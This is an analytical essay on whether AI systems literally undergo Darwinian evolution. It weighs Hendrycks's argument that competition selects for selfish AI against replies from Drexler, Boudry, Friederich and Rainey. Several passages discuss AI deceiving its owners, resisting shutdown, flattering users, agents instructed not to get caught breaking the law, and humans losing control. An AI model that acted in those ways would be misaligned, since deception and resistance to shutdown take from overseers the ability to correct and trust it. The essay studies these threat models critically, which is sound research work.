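Corporations do have complex features, such as accounting systems and supply chains. Yudkowsky attributes these mainly to human intelligence and compares the contributions of design and selection by counting bits. A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024.

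If half of all new companies go bankrupt, bankruptcy supplies one bit of information about what the survivors are like. A test that only one in ten companies passes supplies 3.3 bits. But a complex business plan may take a thousand bits to specify, and getting them from one-in-ten tests alone would take about 300 rounds, with almost no information lost between rounds. Someone who proposes a plan that might work has already ruled out an enormous number that would not, and market selection then acts only on the few plans that people try.

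In biology, by contrast, mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, so selection has to supply nearly all the information. Yudkowsky notes that a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. If the parts had to spread through a population of 100,000 one after another, each taking 768 generations, the same mechanism would take 76,800 generations to evolve. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky complains about people who call both processes "evolutionary", because he considers them "almost absolutely different in a number of important ways".

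Neural networks complicate the argument a little, because no designer writes their weights by hand. The information in the weights comes from engineers' decisions and from training, so a chatbot has its complex abilities before any customer sees it. If customers then choose one of eight chatbots, their choice supplies three bits of information. Competition between companies may explain why that chatbot is popular and may influence what engineers try next, but it does not explain how the chatbot can translate French.

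Evolutionary algorithms are a harder case because they can easily run through many rounds. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that with enough computing power, even a 3 per cent improvement after 768 rounds might be worth having. Yudkowsky replied that such algorithms could match humans on small problems, such as writing a fast program of 37 lines, but failed on larger ones because the number of possible combinations grew too quickly. He was writing in 2007 about algorithms that changed their candidates largely at random. AlphaEvolve starts each round from a language model's informed proposals, so its success is evidence for the power of selection combined with intelligent design, rather than selection alone.

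### Hens and energy traders

In *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007), Yudkowsky warns against using selection as a management tool without checking how strong it is or what it favours. His main example is breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs. A hen can also lay more than its neighbours by bullying them. After generations of this breeding, farmers had to clip the hens' beaks or cage them separately to stop them from pecking each other to death.

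Researchers then bred from the best groups of hens instead of the best individuals. After six generations, average survival had risen from 160 days to 348, and the mass of eggs per bird from 5.3 kilograms to 13.3. At 58 weeks, 20 per cent of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54 per cent of a control group and 89 per cent of a commercial line with unclipped beaks. One reader noted that hens are unusual in living so close together, and that breeders of cows and wheat have steadily raised yields while ignoring such effects.

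Yudkowsky, following a blog called GreyThumb, compares the bullying hens to the traders at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Every year Enron dismissed the lowest-rated 10 per cent of its employees and gave large bonuses to the best. According to the blog, this rewarded aggression and dishonesty, because traders could raise their figures by cheating or undermining colleagues.

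The comparison is a useful warning about measuring the wrong thing, but Enron's staff were not evolving in the Darwinian sense. Traders do not reproduce within the company, so those who were dismissed left no fewer offspring there than those who stayed. Some of the change came from dismissing traders, and some came from traders changing their behaviour to earn a bonus. Another reader objected that ordinary economics explains the second kind of change as the result of a bad incentive. The selection was also weak. Removing the worst tenth of a group ten times leaves 35 per cent of it, which amounts to about 1.5 bits of selection.

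The hens, however, evolved a great deal in six generations. This is consistent with the 768-generation figure, which is for a single new mutation with a small advantage. The breeders applied much stronger selection and used differences that already existed between hens. The hens also did not need to evolve a new organ to become less aggressive. An evolutionary biologist who commented on the post thought Yudkowsky had overemphasised how slow evolution is. The biologist argued that living things took billions of years to become multicellular mainly because little selection favoured it for most of that time, and that simple multicellular forms can evolve quickly in a laboratory under strong selection.

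### When one round is enough

A reader of *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* accepted that the seven requirements may be necessary for complex structures but argued that selection can have drastic effects without building any. For example, nanodevices might copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If a mutation in one device produces offspring without a working stop circuit, these mutants keep copying after the normal devices stop. There are about a million mutants after 20 doublings and about a trillion after 40.

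This objection succeeds. The mutants copy themselves many times, but there is only one selective step, and no later improvement has to build on it. The advantage is also far greater than 3 per cent, because the other devices have stopped reproducing altogether. Engineers designed the copying machinery, so the mutation only has to break a part that restrained it, which is usually much easier to do by accident than building a mechanism.

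The example still depends on some of Yudkowsky's requirements. The devices must replicate, one must differ from the rest, and its offspring must inherit the difference. The example does not require hundreds of rounds of selection, or the frequent deaths that make room for new generations. Encryption would prevent the disaster if it covered the instructions for the stop circuit, because a copying error would then ruin the whole device, but the reader specified that the designers had built the devices "unwisely".

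The same reader gave a second example, from the economist Robin Hanson's work on space colonisation. Even if very few colonists are willing to use up resources recklessly to expand, their type may eventually dominate the frontier. Again, selection changes which type is common without making any type more complex.

Other critics have questioned whether "evolution" needs such a strict definition. One granted that the mathematics of biology does not apply exactly to companies, but argued that knowing how selection works in biology can still help us understand them. That is reasonable. The seven requirements are conditions for selection to be strong enough to produce complex adaptations, not really a definition of evolution. Someone can speak of companies evolving and correctly conclude that incompetent ones tend to disappear. The analogy becomes misleading if they also conclude that companies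 will develop intricate survival mechanisms that nobody planned, because that depends on requirements that companies do not meet.

In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, Remmelt (2025) objects to treating evolution as an algorithm running inside a computer. In Remmelt's view, evolution acts through all the physical interactions between an AI system's parts and their surroundings, as people or machines maintain and reproduce those parts. If so, useful variants can arise outside the code as well as in it. But selection can still build on a variant only if it affects how often whatever carries it is copied, and if the copies keep it.

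### Which claims about AI need many rounds

A complex trait needs cumulative selection to arise, unless design or training can supply it. One round of selection may be enough to make an existing trait more common. For example, suppose someone predicts that AI systems will evolve an elaborate way of hiding from their owners that no one designed and training did not produce. That prediction requires all seven conditions to hold for many generations. A much easier prediction to defend is that flattery will spread if some models already flatter their users and people copy those models more often.

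Sutskever warns that natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. If no AI system yet has such a drive, and only selection can create it, this would take cumulative selection. If training has already produced a few systems that resist being switched off, one round of selection could be enough to make them common, provided that this resistance leads to more copies and the copies inherit it.

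The same is true of Hendrycks's prediction that competition will favour AI agents that deceive people and seek power. Engineers and training may supply the planning and language skills that deception requires, in which case selection would only determine which agents multiply. So Yudkowsky's argument about slow evolution does not refute the prediction. But the prediction still depends on deceptive agents being copied more than honest ones. If people can detect deception and refuse to use deceptive agents, a single round of selection could favour honest agents instead.

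Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a stronger claim when their ecosystem scenario includes new forms of parasitism and manipulation that arise after humans lose control. A single uncontrolled copy could start a population, just as one faulty nanodevice could. But its descendants would have to vary, reproduce and replace one another for many generations to develop complex strategies through selection alone. They might need far fewer generations if they could design their own improvements, but then selection would no longer be the main cause of those strategies.

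## How can a metaphor be told from a literal claim?

Every prediction that AI will evolve parasitism or deception assumes that some kind of AI system has descendants. Whether this is literally true depends on facts about reproduction, as does whether a tumour is literally a parasite. Calling a tumour a parasite is usually a metaphor, because an ordinary tumour dies with its patient. But dogs can catch a venereal cancer whose cells pass from one animal to another, and calling that cancer a parasite is close to literal. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes its cells as a genuine Darwinian population that has accumulated mutations and undergone natural selection over many generations.

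A claim that AI evolves is literal if the speaker can say what reproduces, what its offspring inherit and what counts as its death. People who use evolution as a metaphor usually can't answer these questions, or change their answers partway through the argument.

### AI as a species

Nugen objects to evolutionary language that makes AI seem "individuated", like a separate being with its own boundaries that acts on its own behalf. Nugen recommends that researchers consider the limits of an analogy before using it and work with other disciplines to correct misinformation, because biological stories about machines affect how people deal with them. The objection fits some of the three fields in Nugen's study better than others.

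In evolutionary computing, a "population" is a set of candidate solutions and a "generation" is one round of scoring and copying. "Fitness" is the score that decides which solutions the algorithm copies, whereas in biology it is the expected number of copies. People in the field know that they are using a tool, not describing a living thing, and they feel free to depart from biology. *Embodied artificial evolution*, a position paper from 2012, mentions methods that do not exist in nature, such as combining more than two parents.

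However, the same paper calls the birth of evolutionary computing "another major transition". Biologists use that term for events such as the origin of the genetic code. Nugen's complaint is fair here, because the paper treats a useful search method as an event in the history of life.

Artificial Life researchers have built self-copying computer programs, which they call digital organisms. The programs do copy themselves, so "reproduce" describes them literally. "Organism" is more doubtful as a literal description because it also suggests a body that finds its own food and repairs itself.

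The charge is strongest against writing on existential risk, where "AI" often appears as a single contestant facing humanity. A species is usually defined as a group whose members breed with each other and not with outsiders. AI models have no such barrier, since a developer can train one company's model on the outputs of another's. Rival chatbots also don't share an interest in defeating humans merely because they are all chatbots. But Hendrycks's argument from Lewontin's conditions doesn't require AI to be a species, so correcting the word doesn't refute it. Nugen also studied what researchers write, not how the public reads it, so the effect on audiences is plausible but still unmeasured.

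### Parents, offspring and deaths

The unit of selection is the kind of entity that varies, reproduces and undergoes selection. AI has at least seven candidates, each with its own births and deaths.

| Unit | Parent | Offspring | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A stored file | An exact copy of the file | Someone deletes the copy |
| Fine-tune | The model that the developer starts from | The model after further training | Someone deletes its last copy |
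| Prompt (written instructions) | An existing text | A copied or edited text | People stop using the text |
| Agent | A working set-up of model, tools, memory and instructions | A new set-up that reuses its settings or memory | The owner shuts it down and discards its memory |
| Product | An earlier release | A new release that developers build from it | The company withdraws it |
| Company | An existing company | A spin-off | Bankruptcy or closure |
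| Idea, such as a training method | One team's version | A version that another team learns from it | Nobody uses or remembers it |

Fine-tuned models fit the biological pattern best because each resembles its parent but usually differs from it a little. Exact copies of a weights file also have clear parents, but they are identical, so selection can act only between files with different contents.

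Running copies of a model are usually not copied again, just as the DNA in a chicken's wing is not passed on to its chicks, though they are easy to mistake for offspring. Switching off a chatbot is therefore not a death that matters to selection on weights, but deleting the weights file could be.

Parents and offspring are harder to identify for prompts and agents. People often assemble a prompt from pieces of several others, so it may have many parents. If an owner replaces the model inside an agent but keeps its memory, it is unclear whether the result is the same agent or its child. In the LessWrong exchange *deconfusing ai and evolution*, one side argues that a fully autonomous AI would not be a stably bounded unit like a human body, because its code would be spread out and its hardware parts would keep changing. The other side asks why its designers could not keep the code in one place.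 Selection does not require a physical boundary around each agent, but if there is no fact about how many agents there are, there is also none about which kind leaves the most copies.

Companies are easy to count, but according to Rainey they "do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense", although they vary and compete.

The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that model X flatters its users and model Y does not. Over a year, hobbyists make 90 fine-tunes of X and 10 of Y, all of which behave like their parents, while companies run 100,000 copies of X and a million copies of Y. Flattery is then present in 90 per cent of the fine-tunes but about 9 per cent of the running copies. The claim that flattering AI is taking over may therefore be true of fine-tunes but false of running copies.

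The same event can look like evolution or not, depending on the unit. Suppose a company replaces the model behind its assistant with one it trained from scratch, but keeps the assistant's name and prompt. The product has changed but not reproduced, and the prompt has only survived. The old weights have died if nobody keeps them, but the new weights are not their offspring. An observer who treats the death of the weights and the continuity of the product as parts of one process will see evolution, even though no single unit has both varied and reproduced.

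### Selection on parts and selection on whole systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks people who expect AI to have animal drives are wrong about what selection acts on. His essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (November 2025), which he revised and renamed *The Resource Frame* two months later, argues that selection in machine learning "operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that face survival pressures.

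An animal that fails to stay alive passes nothing on, so everything else that evolution builds depends on self-preservation. AI developers, by contrast, adjust a model's parameters (essentially its weights) until it does well on its training tasks. They choose overall network designs, or architectures, that learn efficiently, and they keep training procedures that reliably produce useful models. None of these steps is aimed at the model's own persistence. Many products also combine dozens of models, each started for one brief task, so there may be no lasting individual to preserve.

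Drexler adds that information flows differently in the two processes. A failed organism contributes nothing to later generations, whereas a poor intermediate state in training helps the algorithm find a better one. AI teams can also adopt each other's published designs at once, while bats will never acquire the wings of birds. In "fleet learning", many running copies of a system share one set of updates based on their combined experience, which preserves knowledge without preserving any particular copy. By the accounting above, none of the copies is a parent, and the shared weights change without reproducing.

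Drexler concludes that present methods do not produce survival drives by default. He accepts that AI systems can still behave in self-preserving ways, for example because they learned the pattern from human writing or because designers gave them persistent goals. But he treats these as contingent behaviours that developers can change, unlike drives around which everything else is organised.

Drexler's argument is mostly right about training. He even concedes too much to Darwinian language, since adjusting the parameters of one model is a transformational change and involves no population. The argument is weaker on what happens after training. Drexler says that "systems get deployed based on how well they serve human purposes", and deployment is a choice among whole systems. A company that builds its next model from its most popular one is selecting whole models, though it selects them for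 usefulness, much as breeders select livestock. The fact that nobody has made survival the objective also matters less than Drexler suggests, since selection does not depend on anyone's aims.

Drexler also argues that his opponents carry the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he need only show that some designs remain steerable. This is a good reply to the claim that every capable system must become a dangerous agent, but it does not answer a Darwinian prediction about which designs will become common. The flocks that Yudkowsky describes presumably included gentle hens, and breeding for eggs still made bullies more common.

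In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes Drexler's sentence about parameters to support a narrower claim, that today's chatbots do not deceive anyone in the biological sense. In biology, deception means sending false information that benefits the sender's survival or reproduction. A moth with deceptive wing markings knows nothing about them, but they fool predators, so more copies of the genes for the markings reach the next generation. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gets no such benefit, since its future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives people successfully.

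This helps because it replaces a question about motives with one about copying. It also makes clear what evidence would count against Boudry. If users rated misleading answers highly, and developers used those ratings to decide which model to build on, successful deception would affect propagation. Whether this happens is an empirical question that the definition of deception cannot settle.

### When ideas are the unit

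Architectures and training procedures pass from team to team as ideas, so part of what Drexler describes is cultural change. Scholars have disagreed since Darwin's time about whether culture literally evolves, and their arguments also apply to AI.

Darwin thought that natural selection acts on words as well as organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) cites a passage in *The Descent of Man* on the competition between words in a language, where shorter and easier forms spread. Darwin wrote that the survival of favoured words "is natural selection", without calling it an analogy. A century later Dawkins proposed the *meme*, a cultural replicator such as a tune or a catchphrase that spreads by being copied from one mind to another. Researchers in memetics, the study of memes, take both the selection and the copying to be literal.

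The economist Geoffrey Hodgson and the organisation theorist Thorbjørn Knudsen defend a more moderate position called generalised Darwinism. They hold that variation, inheritance and selection are abstract principles that apply to societies as literally as to organisms, although the mechanisms differ. In their account, habits and business routines are the replicators, and companies are the interactors. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, a 2017 paper on human cooperation, illustrates the general idea with a social norm. The person from whom someone learns the norm is their "cultural parent", and this learning plays the role that genes play in biology.

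Lewontin, whose conditions Hendrycks applies to AI, rejected evolutionary accounts of culture in *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), written with Joseph Fracchia. They argued that culture has no counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection, and that such accounts leave out power and the particular histories of groups. For example, Spanish spread in Peru after a conquest, and saying that it had higher cultural fitness than Quechua adds nothing to that explanation. Likewise, an AI method may spread because a company that controls many computers requires its staff to use it.

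*Culture does evolve*, a published reply, argues that explanations by particular events are compatible with explanations by general principles, for both species and cultures. This seems right, since an asteroid and natural selection both shaped the history of mammals. But it does not show that selection explains a given cultural change, and an explanation of the Peruvian case must still include the conquest.

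Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, made the dispute more manageable by separating claims of different strength. They start from populational models, which treat culture as a collection of items of different types, and distinguish evolutionary, selectional and replicative models within that group. Each kind assumes everything that the weaker kinds do and something more. The scheme works equally well for a claim about AI, such as one about a new network design:

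- *Populational:* the design's share of new models rose from 10 to 80 per cent.
- *Evolutionary:* its share each year can be explained by the mix of designs in the year before.
- *Selectional:* its share rose because the design suited current hardware, so teams adopted it more often than its rivals.
- *Replicative:* teams also copied it in a way that closely parallels the copying of genes.

A chart of market shares supports only the populational claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most current research on cultural evolution uses the populational framework, and few researchers outside memetics believe that cultural replicators are widespread. So a writer who cites the success of cultural evolution research as support for self-copying "AI memes" is relying on a field that mostly does not make that claim.

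The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others object to the replicative claim because people rarely copy ideas and instead reconstruct them. Someone retelling a story forgets some details, invents others and tends to produce a version that is easy to remember, a tendency Sperber calls *attraction*. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* traces this programme to an interest in features of religion, social classification and ideas about animals that recur across cultures. Sperber and colleagues explain the recurrence by features of thought that all humans share. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that much of culture spreads through argument, communication and selective trust, whose function may not be faithful reproduction.

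The Price equation shows how attraction differs from selection. Suppose that 100 people each tell a story to one other person, and that half of the original versions contain an odd detail. If every listener who hears the detail forgets it, its share falls from 50 per cent to zero. Each version left exactly one copy, so the simpler versions did not spread any faster. The selection term is therefore zero, and the transmission term accounts for the whole change. In AI, ten teams might rebuild a published method from its description and all simplify it to run on the same chips. The result would look like selection, though no variant had outcompeted another.

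Attraction theorists accept that cultural items vary, compete and accumulate changes, but they deny that these items are inherited in the strict sense that natural selection needs. This objection is much weaker against claims about weights, because a computer copies a file exactly instead of reconstructing it from memory. The claim that fine-tunes evolve is therefore easier to defend than a memeticist's claim about culture. But training methods are part of culture, so anyone who says they evolve has to answer Sperber's objection.

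Another practical sign that a field uses evolution as a working theory is that its researchers calculate quantities such as fitness and heritability. *Hanging on to the Edges*, a collection of essays on science, observes that biology journals are full of these calculations for genetic evolution, but that after some forty years of debate, journals of sociology and history are not full of the cultural equivalents. The same point applies to writers on AI who speak of selection pressure without estimating it, although records of model families make such estimates possible.

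### A human and an AI as one individual

Some writers propose a unit that does not yet exist, made of a person and an AI. Open Forum suggests that a symbiosis resembling our relationship with smartphones could create a new kind of individual. This could easily remain a figure of speech, since people have long felt that their tools are part of them. Rainey's work states what would make the claim literal.

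New kinds of individual have arisen before. The cells of animals and plants descend from a merger of two microbes, one of which became the mitochondrion, the part that supplies the cell with energy. The partners now reproduce together. For a human and an AI to form an individual in this sense, pairs would have to differ from one another, produce new pairs and pass on their characteristics as pairs. Even heavy human dependence on AI would not by itself meet these conditions.

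Rainey finds that current language models do not meet this standard. Developers retrain and update them, so the models retain improvements, but they show "persistence without descent". The models can still affect human evolution by changing the conditions in which people live and have children. The phrase "persistence without descent" fits a chatbot that one company runs and updates better than it fits an open-weight model, which thousands of strangers may fine-tune. Those fine-tuned versions do descend from the original model, though not as parts of a human–AI pair.

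*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes two ways in which human-AI pairs could begin to reproduce. AI systems might first form evolving lineages of their own and then enter a partnership with people, as the two microbes did. Or parents might pass AI on to their children. Rainey imagines a society that requires everyone to carry an AI device and copies the algorithms on parents' devices to their children's devices. The AI would not have to reproduce by itself, because society would copy it from parent to child.

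An experiment with bacteria shows that an outside rule can do this. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria, which look yellow when mixed. Every 48 hours, they discarded half the wells and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose the wells at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells closest to yellow, the mixtures survived. No existing interaction held the two kinds of bacteria together. The procedure alone made each well a parent, and Rainey calls such an arrangement a *scaffold*.

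The human version faces a difficulty because people may replace their AI many times within one human generation. A generation lasts about 25 years, so a family that replaced its AI every six months would go through 50 replacements in that time. If each replacement preserved 90 per cent of what made the family's AI distinctive, only about 0.5 per cent would be left after all 50. Pairs could inherit their characteristics only if the important part, such as a store of memories and settings, passed through each replacement almost intact. And if every family used the same company's model with the same settings, selection would have little variation to act on.

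Businesses could make the change much faster. Rainey suggests that if a company's routines, knowledge and decision-making were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system into a new setting, where it would recruit new staff. The new company would resemble its parent far more than an ordinary spin-off does. Market competition would then favour the business–AI combinations that most reliably produced others like themselves, and would tend to keep the employees who complied with the AI's routines. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Rainey calls the scenario speculative, but it is a literal claim that an investigator could check by counting such companies and measuring how closely they resemble their parents.

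### What an analogy can support

An analogy can be useful without being literally true. A field planted with a single variety of potato can lose its whole crop to one disease. Knowing this might prompt an engineer to ask whether a hundred products that rely on one AI model all share its weaknesses. The engineer can find out by testing the products, and because the evidence comes from those tests, the answer will hold whether or not AI evolves.

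An analogy can grow into a literal hypothesis. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* (2021) belongs to a research programme exploring whether patterns of brain activity undergo a Darwinian process. It begins with similarities between learning and evolution, but it also specifies that the literal version needs replicating units, hereditary variation and selection. The hypothesis would fail if nothing in the brain's activity replicated, however much learning resembled evolution in other ways.

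An analogy with biology supports a conclusion about AI only if the cause of the biological result is also present in AI. This applies to comforting conclusions as well as frightening ones. Boudry suggests taking seriously the fact that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal over time. One reason is that a parasite has less opportunity to spread if it kills its host too quickly. An AI system that needed people to keep its data centres running might be similarly restrained. A system that could obtain power and hardware without people would not be, so the history of viruses would give no reason to expect it to become less harmful.

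## Does competition between AI developers select for selfish AI?

Wild animals are often ruthless because ruthless individuals tend to leave more offspring. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between militaries will have the same effect on AI. The argument comes down to five premises:

1. AI systems vary.
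2. New AI systems keep some traits of earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread more than others.
4. Natural selection therefore acts on AI, and competition may make it a stronger influence than developers' safety efforts.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the exceptions in nature will not protect humans.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. The teaching slides *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) summarise his argument in three steps and add that some misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that people did not want, is inevitable under natural selection.

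### From variation to selection

Hendrycks expects many kinds of AI agent to exist at once, because individuals, companies and armies will each adapt AI to their own needs. Traits carry over when developers copy or modify an existing system, or when one system imitates another. Hendrycks also counts it as inheritance when developers train a new model from scratch but reuse network designs, data and training methods that worked before. This is a loose kind of inheritance, but Lewontin's conditions require only some resemblance between generations.

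Systems that are useful, or merely seem useful, will spread. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so built into a company's daily work that removing it would be disruptive. The company is more likely to remove the first. In another example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and other companies to copy it.

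Hendrycks points to the history of AI as evidence that competition can override safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then developed abilities that their makers had not predicted. According to Hendrycks, developers gave up some control at each step because they were competing on performance.

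This history is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will accept an AI that resists them, since most customers would consider such resistance a defect.

Two writers restated the case in 2026, both focusing on its early premises. Rob Brooks, whose article Open Forum republished, treats every new model as more variation for selection to act on. Brooks adds that AI systems could take useful code from unrelated systems, much as bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages. But Brooks accepts that AI would be less likely to cause a catastrophe if humans kept the kind of control over it that breeders have.

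The other restatement is *Darwin's LLMs* (large language models), by the LessWrong user bturtel. It starts from Dawkins's definition of a replicator and describes natural selection as a force that acts "independently of our best intentions". People's choices can add up to something that none of them intended, as in a traffic jam. But people still make most of the decisions about which models to copy, so nobody can predict the outcome without knowing what they choose.

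### What Hendrycks means by selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Male lions kill cubs that other males fathered, because this makes the mother ready to mate sooner. Such killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths.

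The definition refers to information because close relatives share much of it. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder helps relatives that share its genes, so Hendrycks classes it as selfish in this sense. For the same reason, a selfish AI would not always protect itself or hoard power, and might do better by giving resources to its copies.

Hendrycks's examples show how broad the definition is. An AI that automates a task and leaves people unemployed counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a person. So does an AI charming enough that users become attached to it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mazeika and Woodside, describes selfish traits as those that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans". A similar standard would count the power loom as selfish because it put hand weavers out of work.

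Such a broad definition makes the fifth premise easy to defend, because whatever selection favours will have traits that help it spread. But it also weakens the conclusion, because real harms such as unemployment and emotional dependence do not imply that an AI will lie to avoid being switched off. Hendrycks predicts that kind of behaviour too, but that prediction needs separate evidence.

### Why kinship and reciprocity may not help

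Many animals help each other, and biologists have several explanations for this. Hendrycks goes through them and argues that none would lead advanced AI to help humans.

Kin selection explains why animals make sacrifices for relatives. Let *c* be the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the relative and *r* their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. A gene for helping spreads if

rb > c

An animal that gives up one offspring to help a sibling passes on more of its genes if the sibling gains more than two. (Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but the error does not affect the argument.) The relatedness *r* between a human and an AI is zero, so no benefit to the human could make up for a loss to the AI.

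Hendrycks adds that AIs will be kin to one another and will favour each other over humans. This is plausible for copies of a single model but less so for rival models, because biologists measure relatedness against the population average, and two rival models may be no more alike than average.

Reciprocity explains help between animals that can return the favour, either directly or through a good reputation. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them, and Hendrycks thinks humans will have little to offer a far more capable AI. That may be true one day, but today people supply AI with electricity, computer chips and money. His argument applies only once AI no longer needs people to supply them.

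A third explanation, group selection, is that groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. Hendrycks replies that groups of only AIs would outcompete groups that include humans, unless the humans contributed something. Group selection can also make animals hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but viciously attack outsiders.

Finally, more intelligent AI might be more moral. Hendrycks objects that this would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI acts on them. If each of these conditions independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be only 51 per cent.

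But selective breeding can also make one species helpful to another. Sheepdogs work for shepherds, though the two are unrelated, because people have bred from helpful dogs for many generations.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

In their 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich ask how fully AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces*, which arranges populations by how closely they resemble textbook cases of natural selection. Most computer viruses are some way from the textbook case because they copy themselves without mutating. Empires are too, because they grow at different rates but have no clear births. Five dimensions of this space are especially relevant to AI.

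*Copying fidelity* has to be high but not perfect, because perfect copying would produce no mutations. Plant and animal cells make at most about one error for every ten billion DNA letters they copy, so copying a genome of a billion letters produces an error at most about one time in ten. Boudry and Friederich ask whether new AI variants will come from copying errors or from designers. Designers are a much more likely source, because computers can check a copied file against the original.

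A fitness landscape is an imaginary map on which each point is a possible design and its height is the design's fitness. The *smoothness of the fitness landscape* is the degree to which similar designs have similar fitness. On a smooth landscape a population can gain fitness gradually, while on a rugged one a small change may be disastrous. Boudry and Friederich do not say how smooth the landscape is for AI, and the answer probably depends on the unit. A slight change to a model's weights usually has a slight effect, but deleting one character from a program's code can stop it from running.

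*Horizontal transmission* is the passing of traits between individuals that are not parent and offspring. It is common in AI because companies adopt each other's methods. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lines of descent become tangled. For example, a company soon loses its advantage if rivals copy its best idea within months. But the idea still spreads, perhaps faster than it would by descent alone, as antibiotic resistance does among bacteria.

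The *size of changes* also differs. Living things usually evolve through small genetic changes, although a single mutation can occasionally give an animal an extra limb. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, as they did when they moved from explicit rules to neural networks. After such a change, the new system may inherit few of the traits that selection had built up in the old one.

The last dimension is *direction by intelligent designers*, who can decide both which variants to create and which to keep. The first ability worries Müller and his co-authors. Their announcement, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, notes that evolvable AI could improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations, and Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that the more designers direct change, the less Darwinian it is. These views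 are compatible, since design can speed up change while reducing how much of it is due to selection.

The first four dimensions mostly affect how much selection can produce, so they weaken Hendrycks's claim that selection may become a dominant force. But they give little reason to expect the results to be harmless. Bacteria often exchange genes horizontally, which makes them less typical Darwinian populations than moths, but some still cause fatal diseases. Boudry and Friederich therefore base their argument mainly on who decides which variants to keep.

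### Dogs, cats and language models

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Boudry explains in Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* that house cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case, because when dogs attacked humans, people killed those dogs or kept them from breeding, so friendliness became an advantage. Dogs varied, inherited their temperaments and left different numbers of puppies, yet they became friendly rather than ruthless.

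Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is domesticated in this sense. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. Developers also try to remove signs of deceit or power-seeking, which should put systems with those traits at a disadvantage.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". If the term includes breeding, natural selection clearly applies to AI but need not produce selfishness, as dog breeding shows. If it means only blind selection, the kind that shaped lions and liver flukes, it tends to produce selfishness, but Hendrycks has not shown that it acts on AI. The criticism does not affect the first three premises, but it undermines the step from the fourth to the fifth.

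Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Breeders have selected some dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. The preferences of whoever controls AI reproduction will shape AI, and those preferences may be bad.

Dogs, like docile cattle, can carry selfish replicators without being selfish individuals. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people find them cute. Saying that the genes for floppy ears cleverly manipulate breeders adds nothing to this simpler explanation.

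Selection can favour weights that are good at getting copied without making the AI that runs on them selfish. The weights of an obedient assistant, for example, could spread very successfully because people keep copying an assistant that does what they ask. Hendrycks's AI Safety Book therefore concludes too quickly that selection on AI will tend to produce selfish behaviour, on the grounds that it acts at the level of information, where nothing like kinship favours altruism.

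### Would a market breed for safety?

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and rejected it in an appendix. He argues that a company under competitive pressure has to choose whichever AI keeps it in business, even if a gentler one is available. If it holds back, a rival may build a more selfish and more successful version. Companies may also become so dependent on an agent that they can no longer replace it. Hendrycks therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, since competition determines most of the companies' choices.

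This reply shows that a human breeder is not always free, but not that competition rewards selfishness. Boudry and Friederich give aviation as a counterexample. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, investigators study accidents and governments set standards. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also cite nuclear power, which is now one of the safest sources of energy, although critics had expected it to become more dangerous as companies competed to build cheap reactors.

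The examples show that competition doesn't always erode safety, but they may not carry over to AI. A plane crash is obvious and expensive for the airline, but people misled by an AI system may never find out, and they may not be the developer's customers.

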